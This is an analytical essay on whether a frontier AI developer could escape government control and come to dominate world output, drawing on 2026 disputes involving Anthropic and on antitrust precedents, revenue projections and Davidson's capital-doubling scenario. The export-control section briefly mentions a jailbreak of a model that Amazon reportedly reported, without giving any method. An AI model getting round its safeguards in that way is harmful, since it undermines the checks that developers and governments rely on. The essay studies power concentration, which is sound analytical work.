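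Forethought also expects the government to take over a private project anyway, but in a hurry and without other countries. It would rather have a coalition of democracies set up a joint project in advance, under temporary rules that the members must renegotiate after some years. Each member would have a fixed, weighted vote, because a country could otherwise gain power after AGI by rapidly increasing its population, including digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would get large benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty, to give them less reason to steal the models or attack the project.

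Forethought holds these conclusions weakly. It claims only that taking the possibility of a world government seriously makes such arrangements more attractive, not that they are best all things considered.

The note's case against rule by a company depends on the government acting while it is still stronger than the company. A government that watches a company's public models could miss a much better one that the company uses only internally. Seizing the company might also become disruptive well before the company could defend itself by force. If hospitals, banks and tax offices all ran on its AI, an official who ordered troops into its data centres would need to be sure that someone could keep those services running.

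### How a company might win time

A company can escape its government's control just by delaying action until the drawbacks of acting are too great. It can do this by lobbying against new rules, challenging orders in court and making itself useful to the officials who might otherwise restrain it.

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* took Anthropic's disputes with the American government as evidence that this can work. In August 2026, the post's author thought Anthropic was prevailing, largely because its technology was indispensable. A commenter expected a fast transition to leave the developer in charge rather than the government that "nominally controls" the territory around its headquarters. The author agreed that faster progress favours the company, but thought a leading company's bargaining power depends on a meaningful lead over the second. If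 OpenAI and Anthropic stayed level, the author expected power to go to parts of the American government together with a few critical groups of developers.

If a government came to depend on the company, the two would share interests. Officials could protect the company from competitors and foreign regulators, and in return the company could give them surveillance, military power or money. Each would have less reason to restrain the other. Forethought's distinction between private and government-led projects would then matter less, because a project could be legally private while a few officials and executives directed it together.

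### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began over terms of use. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses", according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

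On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would label it a "supply chain risk", a designation for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Hegseth also threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence. The threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential. Both show what a government can do to a company that depends on its laws. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

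Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. His leverage therefore came partly from competition. If Anthropic had been the only developer with AI good enough for military work, the department could still have threatened to compel it, but it could not have credibly threatened to buy elsewhere.

Officials found it hard to do without the company's best model, even with competitors available. In April, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's newest model, inside the government. Three days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency, which the Department of Defense oversees, was already using it. At the time, the government was arguing in court that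 Anthropic's tools threatened national security.

Courts have split over Hegseth's two designations of Anthropic, which he made under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and an order that military contractors do no business with Anthropic. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. Four weeks later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority thought it reasonable to worry that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and make military operations fail. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation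 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Each side thus kept some leverage. The Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts, which the company says has cost it billions of dollars in business. Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite this pressure, and its revenue continued to grow rapidly. The claim that Anthropic was prevailing predates the September ruling against the company, which weakens but does not overturn it.

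The appeals court might have reasoned differently about a larger company. When it refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed interference with wartime decisions against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Harm to a company that produced a tenth of world output would not be contained. Judges might then hesitate to let the government act if they feared a recession more than the company, or hesitate to stop it if they feared the company more.

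The dispute also revealed a limit on a supplier's power, because Anthropic could not see how the department used its special version of Claude or enforce its restrictions by technical means. The restrictions existed only in the contract. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government with its own copy of a model's weights controls the model on its own terms, because no supplier can withdraw it. A copy would protect a government against a sudden cut-off, but less against gradually becoming dependent on the company if it kept producing better models that the government also needed.

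### The June export controls

The clearest demonstration of state power came on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could not comply without disabling both models for all its customers. Anthropic disagreed with the order but disabled them.

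Amazon had reportedly told the government about a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, wrote that Amazon's report made the White House worry about China's access to Mythos 5. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and its main cloud supplier, so a developer's own partner can prompt the government to act against it by sharing information. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

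The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of its kind of American export-control powers. The government issued the order without first proving anything to a court, and the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A government that can withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people in one evening can act against a company much faster than its competitors or customers can.

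Anthropic got the models back on sale on 1 July by negotiating. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter described by DW that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. He said the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). The government had the leverage throughout, but the ban lasted only 19 days, and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale.

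As Anthropic described it, the order covered foreign nationals, so American employees could presumably go on using the models for research. Export controls can cut a developer's sales and make it harder to employ foreign researchers, but they would do less to restrain a developer that already meant to keep its best AI private and had enough money to operate without customers.

### A voluntary framework that companies may have to follow

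OpenAI was more accommodating two weeks later. On 26 June it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and attributed the limit to a government request. RANE (2026) reported the company as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Officials approved a wider release by 8 July, after a delay of about twelve days. The government obtained OpenAI's cooperation without issuing an order, just after Anthropic's experience had shown what might follow a refusal.

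The formal policy was supposed to be milder. A draft executive order in May would have let developers voluntarily submit their most capable models for government testing up to 90 days before release, and it expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Trump cancelled the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks had phoned him that morning with concerns, shared by some in the industry, that voluntary testing might become licensing and let China catch up.

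This is good evidence that people close to the industry can block even a weak measure, though they blocked this one only briefly. Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the revision shortened the testing period from 90 days to 30 and kept the statement that nothing in the order created a licence. Critics of the companies also have influence in Washington. More than 60 allies of the president had urged him to make testing compulsory.

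Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the June actions made the voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. It points to the combination of early government testing, export controls on a company that had displeased the administration, and official approval of a competitor's release. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner wrote in Lawfare that it was still unclear which models the framework covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

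The legal basis for such a system is weak. Just Security, another legal publication, points out that the administration could not create compulsory licensing unless an existing law allowed it or Congress passed a new one, and predicts that courts would block any attempt. A company with enough money and patience could therefore refuse and sue. Neither developer did so in June. A few weeks' delay did them less harm than fighting a government that had other ways to punish them, but a company about to gain an overwhelming lead might choose differently.

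Licensing can also help a company dominate. Conner warns that a president could hold back one developer's model and approve that of a rival, perhaps one his family had invested in, without explaining either decision. The 2026 cases show that the American government can restrain a developer when it wants to, but they give much less evidence about whether it would restrain one that served its interests.

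### Bills and an industry regulator

Congress could give this power a firmer legal basis. Conner wants a clear legal process for temporarily restricting a model, with public disclosure and court review, and cites the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. None is law, but each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

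The bills concern what a model might do, so a developer whose models passed every test could still grow without limit. The SAFE AI Act would most directly affect one company's power. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn of a breakthrough the company was keeping from the public. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which could stop a leader from pulling away. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, which is long compared with the timetables people expect for one developer's takeoff.

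An industry body like the one Hassabis proposes, modelled on the securities industry's FINRA, could hire experts and update its rules faster than Congress. It would work best among several companies of similar size, each with a reason to report the others. If one developer far outgrew the rest, the body might rely on that developer for most of its money and technical knowledge. FINRA itself polices how brokers behave and has no general mandate to limit their size.

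### What antitrust law can do

Governments designed antitrust law to limit private economic power. Its main American provision against single companies, section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids monopolising a market, though being a monopoly is legal. In a 1966 case against the alarm company Grinnell, the Supreme Court distinguished deliberately gaining or keeping monopoly power from growth through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". A developer that won its customers with better AI would be acting legally under this test. It might break the law if it then forced them into exclusive contracts or cut off a supplier that also served its rivals.

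Antitrust law also applies to markets one at a time, while economic domination concerns a share of the whole economy. In a 1945 opinion in the case against the aluminium company Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market is enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% is doubtful, and that 33% is certainly too little. A company that held 55% of every market would produce more than half of world output, yet by Hand's rule of thumb it would not clearly have a monopoly in any of them. At the lower threshold of 10% of world output, a company spread evenly across the economy would hold only 10% of each market, well below the 33% that Hand considered too little.

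Governments can act against a merger before the buyer becomes a monopoly. Companies must report large deals in advance, and American law forbids acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition. These rules could slow a developer that tried to dominate by buying chipmakers, drug companies and manufacturers, but they would do little about one that built its own factories. They also would not easily catch deals that stop short of a purchase, like Microsoft's with Inflection.

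Major cases against single companies have usually taken years:

| Company | Government sued | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | November 1906 | Supreme Court upheld its break-up, May 1911 | 4½ years |
| IBM | January 1969 | Government dropped the case, January 1982 | 13 years |
| AT&T | November 1974 | Break-up took effect, January 1984 | 9 years |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | Settlement after an appeals court reversed a break-up order, November 2001 | 3½ years |
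| Google (search) | October 2020 | Judge ordered it to share some data but not to sell its browser, September 2025 | 5 years |

*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* describes a hypothetical developer whose yearly revenue grows from about $10 billion in 2025 to tens of trillions in less than four years. At that speed, all of this growth could happen between the government filing a lawsuit and a judge deciding on a remedy. The government would also have to sue at the start, when the company was still an ordinary firm and the evidence against it was thin.

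A judge can sometimes order a company to stop a practice while a case continues, which would help if one practice was driving its growth. Courts would find it harder to halt growth that came from many lawful sales. Governments can act much faster through export controls or emergency powers, as the June order showed, but those powers belong to the executive and are meant for national security. Officials who used them to protect competition would have to go beyond that purpose, and the company would probably challenge that in court.

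An AI developer would be easier to break up than older companies in one respect, because a court could give every successor a copy of the same model, which it could not do with an oil company's wells. It could then divide the staff, data centres and chips among them. The split would restore competition only if no successor kept a decisive advantage in compute, and it would give more companies control of a powerful model.

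### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870, when his business refined about a tenth of America's oil. By about 1880 it controlled around 90% of refining. It had cut costs through large, efficient refineries, but also obtained secret discounts from railways and bought rivals who could not get them. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890. In 1892 Ohio's highest court ordered the state's Standard Oil company to leave the trust that held the group together, and the owners eventually reorganised the group under a New Jersey company. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split the business into 34 companies.

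The state won about three decades after Standard reached its peak share. By then, new oilfields in Texas and elsewhere had supported competitors such as Gulf and Texaco, and Standard's share of refining had fallen to around 65%. In the break-up, shareholders received stock in each successor company, and Rockefeller became richer as the stock rose in price. Breaking up a dominant AI developer could likewise restore competition while leaving the wealth with the same owners.

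Standard Oil was also far too small to test whether a state can control a company that dominates an economy. Around 1905 it earned roughly $80 million a year, or about 0.3% of American output of about $30 billion. Its value added was higher, but not by enough to change the comparison. A government could sue it without endangering most other industries or its own ability to function. Standard also could not use its refineries to invent better ones every few months, so during the decades the state spent on it, competitors had time to find new oil and the company did not escape control.

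### The East India Company

The East India Company is a better precedent for a firm with political power. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. Its forces won the battle of Plassey in Bengal in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces, where many millions of people lived. By 1803 it had an army of around 200,000 men, most of them Indian.

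The British state shared in the East India Company's gains. In 1767 the company agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year, and many members of Parliament held its shares. Some of its officials came home with fortunes and bought seats in Parliament. These shared interests help to explain why Parliament took so long to take over the company, and people fear that an AI developer and its government could become tied together in the same way.

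Parliament gained control over the East India Company mainly when the company needed something. In 1773 a financial crisis forced the company to ask for help. The government lent it £1.4 million and imposed a law regulating how it ruled Bengal. An act in 1784 put its political decisions under a government board. When its charter came up for renewal in 1813, Parliament ended its monopoly on most trade with India, and in 1833 it made the company stop trading altogether. The company went on governing until a large rebellion broke out in 1857, and the Crown took over its territory and army the following year, 85 years after the first regulating act.

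*On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* mentions the East India Company beside Genghis Khan and Napoleon as a power that moved too slowly to dominate the world. The comparison overlooks that the company's own government absorbed it in stages, and no alliance of rivals defeated it. Forethought expects a government to absorb an AI company in the same way. The British state then ruled the people the company had governed, so absorption did not give them power.

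The East India Company is a less reassuring precedent for an AI developer in several respects. It repeatedly needed loans, charters and the protection of the Royal Navy. A developer that earned enough from its own AI might not need any equivalent of these, and it would have no charter to renew every twenty years. The East India Company also never tried to become stronger than Britain itself.

Geography, however, would make an American AI developer easier for its government to control than the East India Company was. A ship took several months to carry orders from London to Calcutta, so the company's men in India could start a war before anyone in Britain heard of it. Its army was on another continent, beyond the reach of the police. Much of an American AI developer's staff and many of its data centres are inside the United States, where officials can arrive the same day. That advantage would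 shrink if the developer moved its most important data centres abroad, or if AI took over work that officials could otherwise halt by getting staff to stop.

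## How fast a company would have to grow to outproduce the world

Governments, courts and competitors need time to react, so it matters how quickly one company could grow from an ordinary size to more than half of world output. The simplest estimate extends a developer's recent revenue growth into the future. That method has obvious faults, and the more serious arguments rely instead on how fast AI could build factories and machines once it had automated research.

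### Anthropic's revenue in 2026

Anthropic is the natural test case. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* reports that a search found no company, in any industry or period, that had grown as fast from a similar size without relying on acquisitions or government contracts.

Willison (2026) collected Anthropic's announcements, which put its run-rate revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and above $30 billion on 6 April. In late May the company announced that it had passed $47 billion earlier that month. In August, Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) cited one unnamed person for a figure above $65 billion at the end of July. The latest figure, from the company's filing with the US securities regulator, is about $81 billion on 31 October, up from about $71 billion a month earlier (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to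 an $81 Billion*).

Anthropic calculates its annualized revenue as 13 times the last 28 days of usage fees plus 12 times one month of subscription fees, so one busy month can raise it a lot. Revenue under standard accounting rules is a useful check. The first-quarter figure below comes from 杨's *Anthropic 7月年化营收据称超650亿美元，较去年年底增超7倍*, and the other two from the filing.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue × 4 |
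|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | | $19 billion |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | 144% | $46 billion |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | 47% | $68 billion |

Third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, which is between the run-rates for the end of July and the end of September. The figures Anthropic and its investors have been quoting therefore look sound.

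The revenue figures still make Anthropic look a little stronger than it is. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) points out that when a customer buys Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the whole price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of such sales. This difference matters when comparing the two companies because, according to Nolan, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found breaking its usage policies.

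Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, and that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, mainly because it had to rent expensive compute at short notice. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown to customers disliking several Claude models and to OpenAI's Astra being impressive. He expected growth to pick up again, and the 14% rise in October suggests he was right, though one month is limited evidence. The company warns in its filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

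### Extending the line

If Anthropic's revenue tripled every year from $65 billion while the world economy stayed at $120 trillion, its revenue would equal 1% of the world economy, or $1.2 trillion, after 2.7 years. It would equal 10% after 4.7 years and 50% after 6.2 years, in the autumn of 2032. The number of years needed to reach a given revenue is ln(revenue ÷ $65 billion) ÷ ln 3.

Starting from October's $81 billion moves the last date by only about three weeks. The run-rate rose by 25% in the three months to the end of October, slightly less than the 32% a quarter that tripling requires. The growth rate matters far more than the starting point:

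| Yearly growth from $81 billion | Years to 1% | Years to 10% | Years to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue triples | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Revenue doubles | 3.9 | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| Revenue grows by 50% | 6.6 | 12.3 | 16.3 |
| Revenue grows by 25% | 12.1 | 22.4 | 29.6 |

World output would grow too. If it grew by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, the company would need about three more months to reach half of it in the tripling case and about eight more years in the 25% case.

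These calculations also treat revenue as value added, which is smaller. PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, at about 44% in the second quarter. If value added were the same share of revenue, using it would cut the estimate of a company's current size by more than half, but a company that tripled every year would reach the halfway mark only about nine months later.

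If a company grew this fast, most of the increase in its share of world output would come at the end. Its share would take about two years to go from 1% to 10% and only 18 months to go from 10% to 50%. A government that waited until the company was as large as a great power would have less time to act than any of the antitrust cases described above took.

People with money at stake expect much slower growth. 杨 relays a report that Anthropic internally forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028. If the last quarter of 2026 matches October's run-rate, the company will take in about $53 billion this year, so the forecast implies that revenue will almost double each year. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify the $965 billion valuation investors gave it in May, which means growth of 60% to 70% a year. If revenue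 instead tripled every year until 2030, it would exceed $4 trillion, about ten times as much.

But Anthropic has also made commitments that only make sense if it keeps growing. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) put its promised spending on compute and infrastructure at $895.4 billion, of which $70 billion is due within twelve months. The total is eleven times the October run-rate.

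In the year to September, the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose about 12.5-fold, from about 950 to about 11,900, and quarterly revenue rose by almost the same multiple. Anthropic has therefore been growing mainly by adding large customers. If it tripled its revenue every year for six more years in the same way, it would need nearly nine million of them, far more than there are large companies in the world. For revenue to keep tripling, each customer would have to spend vastly more long before then.

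### Epoch AI's version and its warning

In August, You and Bye of Epoch AI did a similar calculation for frontier AI developers as a whole. Anthropic and OpenAI together had a revenue run-rate of about $105 billion. If frontier AI revenue tripled every year, it would reach the size of the current world economy in about six years. They said they had calculated this "very naively" and that it was not a reasonable forecast, but they argued that growth must either slow within six years or reshape the whole economy.

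Some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI, which it can do only once. Combining the companies' revenue removes this effect, which makes Anthropic look unusual. The combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew 3.5 times in the first eight months of 2026. But in 2026 it nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

You and Bye think that 2026 might turn out to be a temporary spurt. ChatGPT set off a similar spurt in 2023, when OpenAI's revenue rose more than tenfold, and growth then fell to threefold in 2024. Coding agents seem to have passed a similar threshold in late 2025. A new product typically spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it runs out of new customers. AI revenue may be the sum of several such curves, so its future depends on how many more thresholds there are, such as AI that can run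 large projects or do most office work. If models stopped improving, revenue could still rise for years, because many customers have yet to adopt what already exists, but it would eventually level off.

The obvious objection is that extending any young company's growth far enough gives an absurd result. According to Axios, Google's revenue rose from about $400 million in 2002 to $6 billion in 2005, a factor of about 2.5 a year. Another ten years at that rate would have brought it to $50 trillion in 2015, two thirds of that year's world output. Google's parent company actually took in about $75 billion, so the projection would have been more than 600 times too high.

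This objection shows that past growth alone is very weak evidence of domination, but not that growth must stop at any particular size. Google ran out of advertising to sell, while an AI that could do most paid work would have a much larger market. That market is still limited, and Anthropic estimates that all the work its models could do is worth $30 trillion a year. A company that tripled every year from $81 billion would reach that amount, a quarter of today's world output, in about 5.4 years. Reaching half would still require physical production or a much larger economy.

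### Why a larger economy could pull ahead

In August 2025, Forethought published Tom Davidson's analysis of whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. It deals directly with physical production and includes an appendix about companies.

In the formula given earlier, Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), an economy's growth rate rises with its output, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. Economists call this superexponential growth. An economy that starts out growing at 4% a year doubles after 12.5 years, again after another 6.25, and again after just over three more. Its output approaches infinity as it nears the 25-year mark. An economy that starts at half the size initially grows at 2% a year and doubles only once in those 25 years.

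The actual growth rate would hit some limit. Davidson thinks that for a leader to end up with nearly all of world output, economies would have to start doubling every couple of years, compared with about every 30 years in recent history. He finds it plausible that the best possible technology could double mental labour and physical infrastructure in weeks.

### Trade, self-sufficiency and copying

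Because other countries can trade among themselves, a leading country needs more than half of world output to pull ahead alone. Davidson considers it quite plausible that the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold in the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States from about 25% to about 70%. (If US output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, from a third to eight thirds, its share would be 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

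A company would start with a much smaller share of world output. The same eightfold rise in output relative to everyone else's would take a company from 1% to about 7.5%.

The leader would also depend on trade, since no country makes everything it needs. Chipmaking is spread over many countries, and if the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip-printing machines. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts everyone's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. If its output then doubled every year, it would return to its earlier level in about 19 months, and if it doubled every month, in about seven weeks. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

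This reply works less well for a company. A country that stops trading still has farms, power stations and hospitals, whereas an AI developer that stopped trading today would have no electricity. The developer could use the same strategy only after acquiring most kinds of production for itself, and by then it would already be close to dominating.

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that a leader's technology spreads to others (technological diffusion). Followers can copy discoveries that the leader has to make, which is how Japan and China grew so much faster than America for decades. He notes that even OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph showing that the model did better when it had more compute to think with, made similar systems much easier to build. Buyers can also take robots and chips apart to learn how they work. To stop this, a government would have to block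 many profitable sales that its own companies would be competing fiercely to make.

He also expects technology to spread because of where factories are. If American companies had superintelligent AI but most of the world's machines and manual workers were elsewhere, the quickest way to profit would be for the AI to tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots with the equipment they already have. Those robots would then be in Germany, and so would the robots they build.

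One company could dominate even if AI technology spreads between countries. In the German example, competition between several AI sellers would leave most of the gain with the German factory owners. But a single seller could charge monopoly prices, take most of the gain and perhaps use it to buy the factories. It would then own the robots even though they stayed in Germany.

He also considers the objection that a group which outgrew the rest would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal economies left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the other 25. Countries that foresaw this might prefer not to start. A single country would not face this problem, because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away, and a company whose leadership fully controlled its AI would be in a similar position.

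### Resources in space

A leader could also grow by taking resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured most of the rest would have an economy far larger than the Earth's.

Davidson is unsure whether taking resources in space would let anyone become dominant in the first place. A country with 60% of world output might be able to take only 60% of the new resources, especially if others understood the danger of letting it take more. It would do better only if the first to arrive had some advantage over those who came later. But space could make a temporary lead permanent. If a country has 90% of world output because its technology is better, others will catch up technologically once it reaches the limits of what technology can do. But if it has taken 90% of the solar system's resources by then, it will keep its lead in output.

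For a company, this matters mainly for keeping dominance rather than gaining it. The company would also need its government's cooperation for longer, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to authorise and supervise what private companies do in space.

### The race for physical capital

Davidson's scenario for a company begins with a monopoly on frontier AI. One developer automates AI research before the others, and its algorithms improve very quickly for a while. It then makes the lead last, perhaps by buying up most of the world's compute, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals with cyberattacks. It could afford the compute because its superior demonstrations attract more investment or its better algorithms let it earn more from each chip. Meanwhile it holds off the government by fighting it in court and making officials dependent on its services.

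At that point the company would control nearly all of the world's mental labour, adjusted for quality, but it would own few of the machines needed to turn plans into goods. So it would have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before another developer automated research and ended the monopoly. A rival might do that within months or a few years.

It could not simply buy that much. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, and a company that spent $1 trillion a year would hardly make a dent in it. The company would have to build machines that build more machines. He supposes, generously, that it has acquired $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months left. If the capital doubles every month, it grows like this:

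| Months | Company's physical capital | Everyone else's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 trillion | $400 trillion |
| 3 | $8 trillion | $400 trillion |
| 6 | $64 trillion | $400 trillion |
| 8 | $256 trillion | $400 trillion |
| 9 | $512 trillion | $400 trillion |

If the company's capital doubles every month, its output passes the rest of the world's in the ninth month. If its capital doubles once a year instead, the same growth takes nearly nine years, and rivals would have plenty of time to build equally good AI.

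The starting sum matters much less than the doubling time, because a company that starts with half as much needs only one more doubling. On 30 September Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. If it could turn all of that into self-copying machinery, it would need 11.4 doublings to pass $400 trillion, compared with 8.6 for a company that started with $1 trillion.

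The example assumes that everyone else's capital stays constant, which makes overtaking look easier than it would be. This simplification matters little if the company doubles its capital every month and the rest of the world doubles its own every year, since overtaking then takes about nine and a half months. But if some of the new technology leaks out and the rest of the world starts doubling its capital every two months, overtaking takes more than 17 months. If the others match the company's speed, it never overtakes them. The company needs growth that others cannot copy for most of a year, and the German example suggests that it would be hard to prevent copying while still trading with everyone.

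Doubling capital every month is also far outside experience. The world now invests about a quarter of its output, or some $30 trillion a year. At that pace, it would take about 13 years to rebuild the existing $400 trillion of capital, even if nothing wore out. A company that doubled its capital monthly would need its mines, smelters, power plants and factories to produce a complete copy of themselves in 30 days, and it would need space for the copy. These calculations also value everything at today's prices. If robots became 500 times as plentiful, each would be worth much less, while land and minerals that other people own would probably become more expensive.

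Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI, and he thought monthly doubling was unlikely at that stage. He concluded that one company outgrowing the world "isn't likely, but does seem surprisingly plausible". He noted that a government would have strong national security reasons to intervene, since the company could turn its industrial strength into military strength.

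He later revised the estimate upwards. He had based it on what a company could build with AGI, but came to think he should consider AI just after a software intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and its abilities rise rapidly through better algorithms, without waiting for more chips. AI much better than AGI might design machines that copied themselves far faster. The revised argument therefore depends even more on whether AI can greatly speed up AI research.

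### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Google DeepMind looked for signs that AI was speeding up the lab's own AI progress and found no significant effect. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the lab reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, yet its internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

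AI could write most of the code without making research much faster, because coding is only part of the work. Suppose writing code takes up 30% of a research project and AI makes it instantaneous. The other 70%, which includes choosing experiments and waiting for them to run, would take as long as before, so the whole project would go only about 1.4 times as fast. To get a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to cut the project's total time by 90%.

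The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Google released several models that autumn, so things may have changed between the October report and the interview. AI could also contribute a lot to progress without making it faster than the old trend, if the easier improvements are running out. The October report deserves more weight because it is based on measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about a product he is responsible for.

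In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI development a great deal. All of the update's forecasters now agree on this, though previously even the one who expected such AI soonest gave only even odds of its arriving before 2029. The forecasters put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

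That estimate and Google's finding concern different companies, so both could be right. If they are, one developer may already be improving faster than another, which is how a decisive lead would begin under the argument for domination. But Google's models were level with the other leaders' in the autumn, so any such advantage had not yet produced a large gap between publicly available models. If Kavukcuoglu is also right, AI is helping more than one leading developer improve its models. A general speed-up would bring superintelligence closer without making one company dominant, although even a short lag behind the leader would then matter more.

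### Organisations and chips

Faster research would still have to change how the world produces things. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

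This is a strong reason to doubt the revenue extrapolation. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, so Anthropic's growth in coding may be a poor guide to sales in hospitals or local government. The objection is weaker against Davidson's scenario, in which the company builds its own organisations instead of waiting for existing ones to reorganise. But the company would still need permits, land, grid connections and suppliers, and other organisations would decide how quickly it got them.

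The growth of AI computing power indicates how fast a physical industry can expand when money is plentiful and demand is intense. Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If AI revenue tripled every year while the computing power sold grew 2.5-fold, revenue per unit of new computing power would have to rise by 20% a year, tripling in six years, although competition usually pushes that price down.

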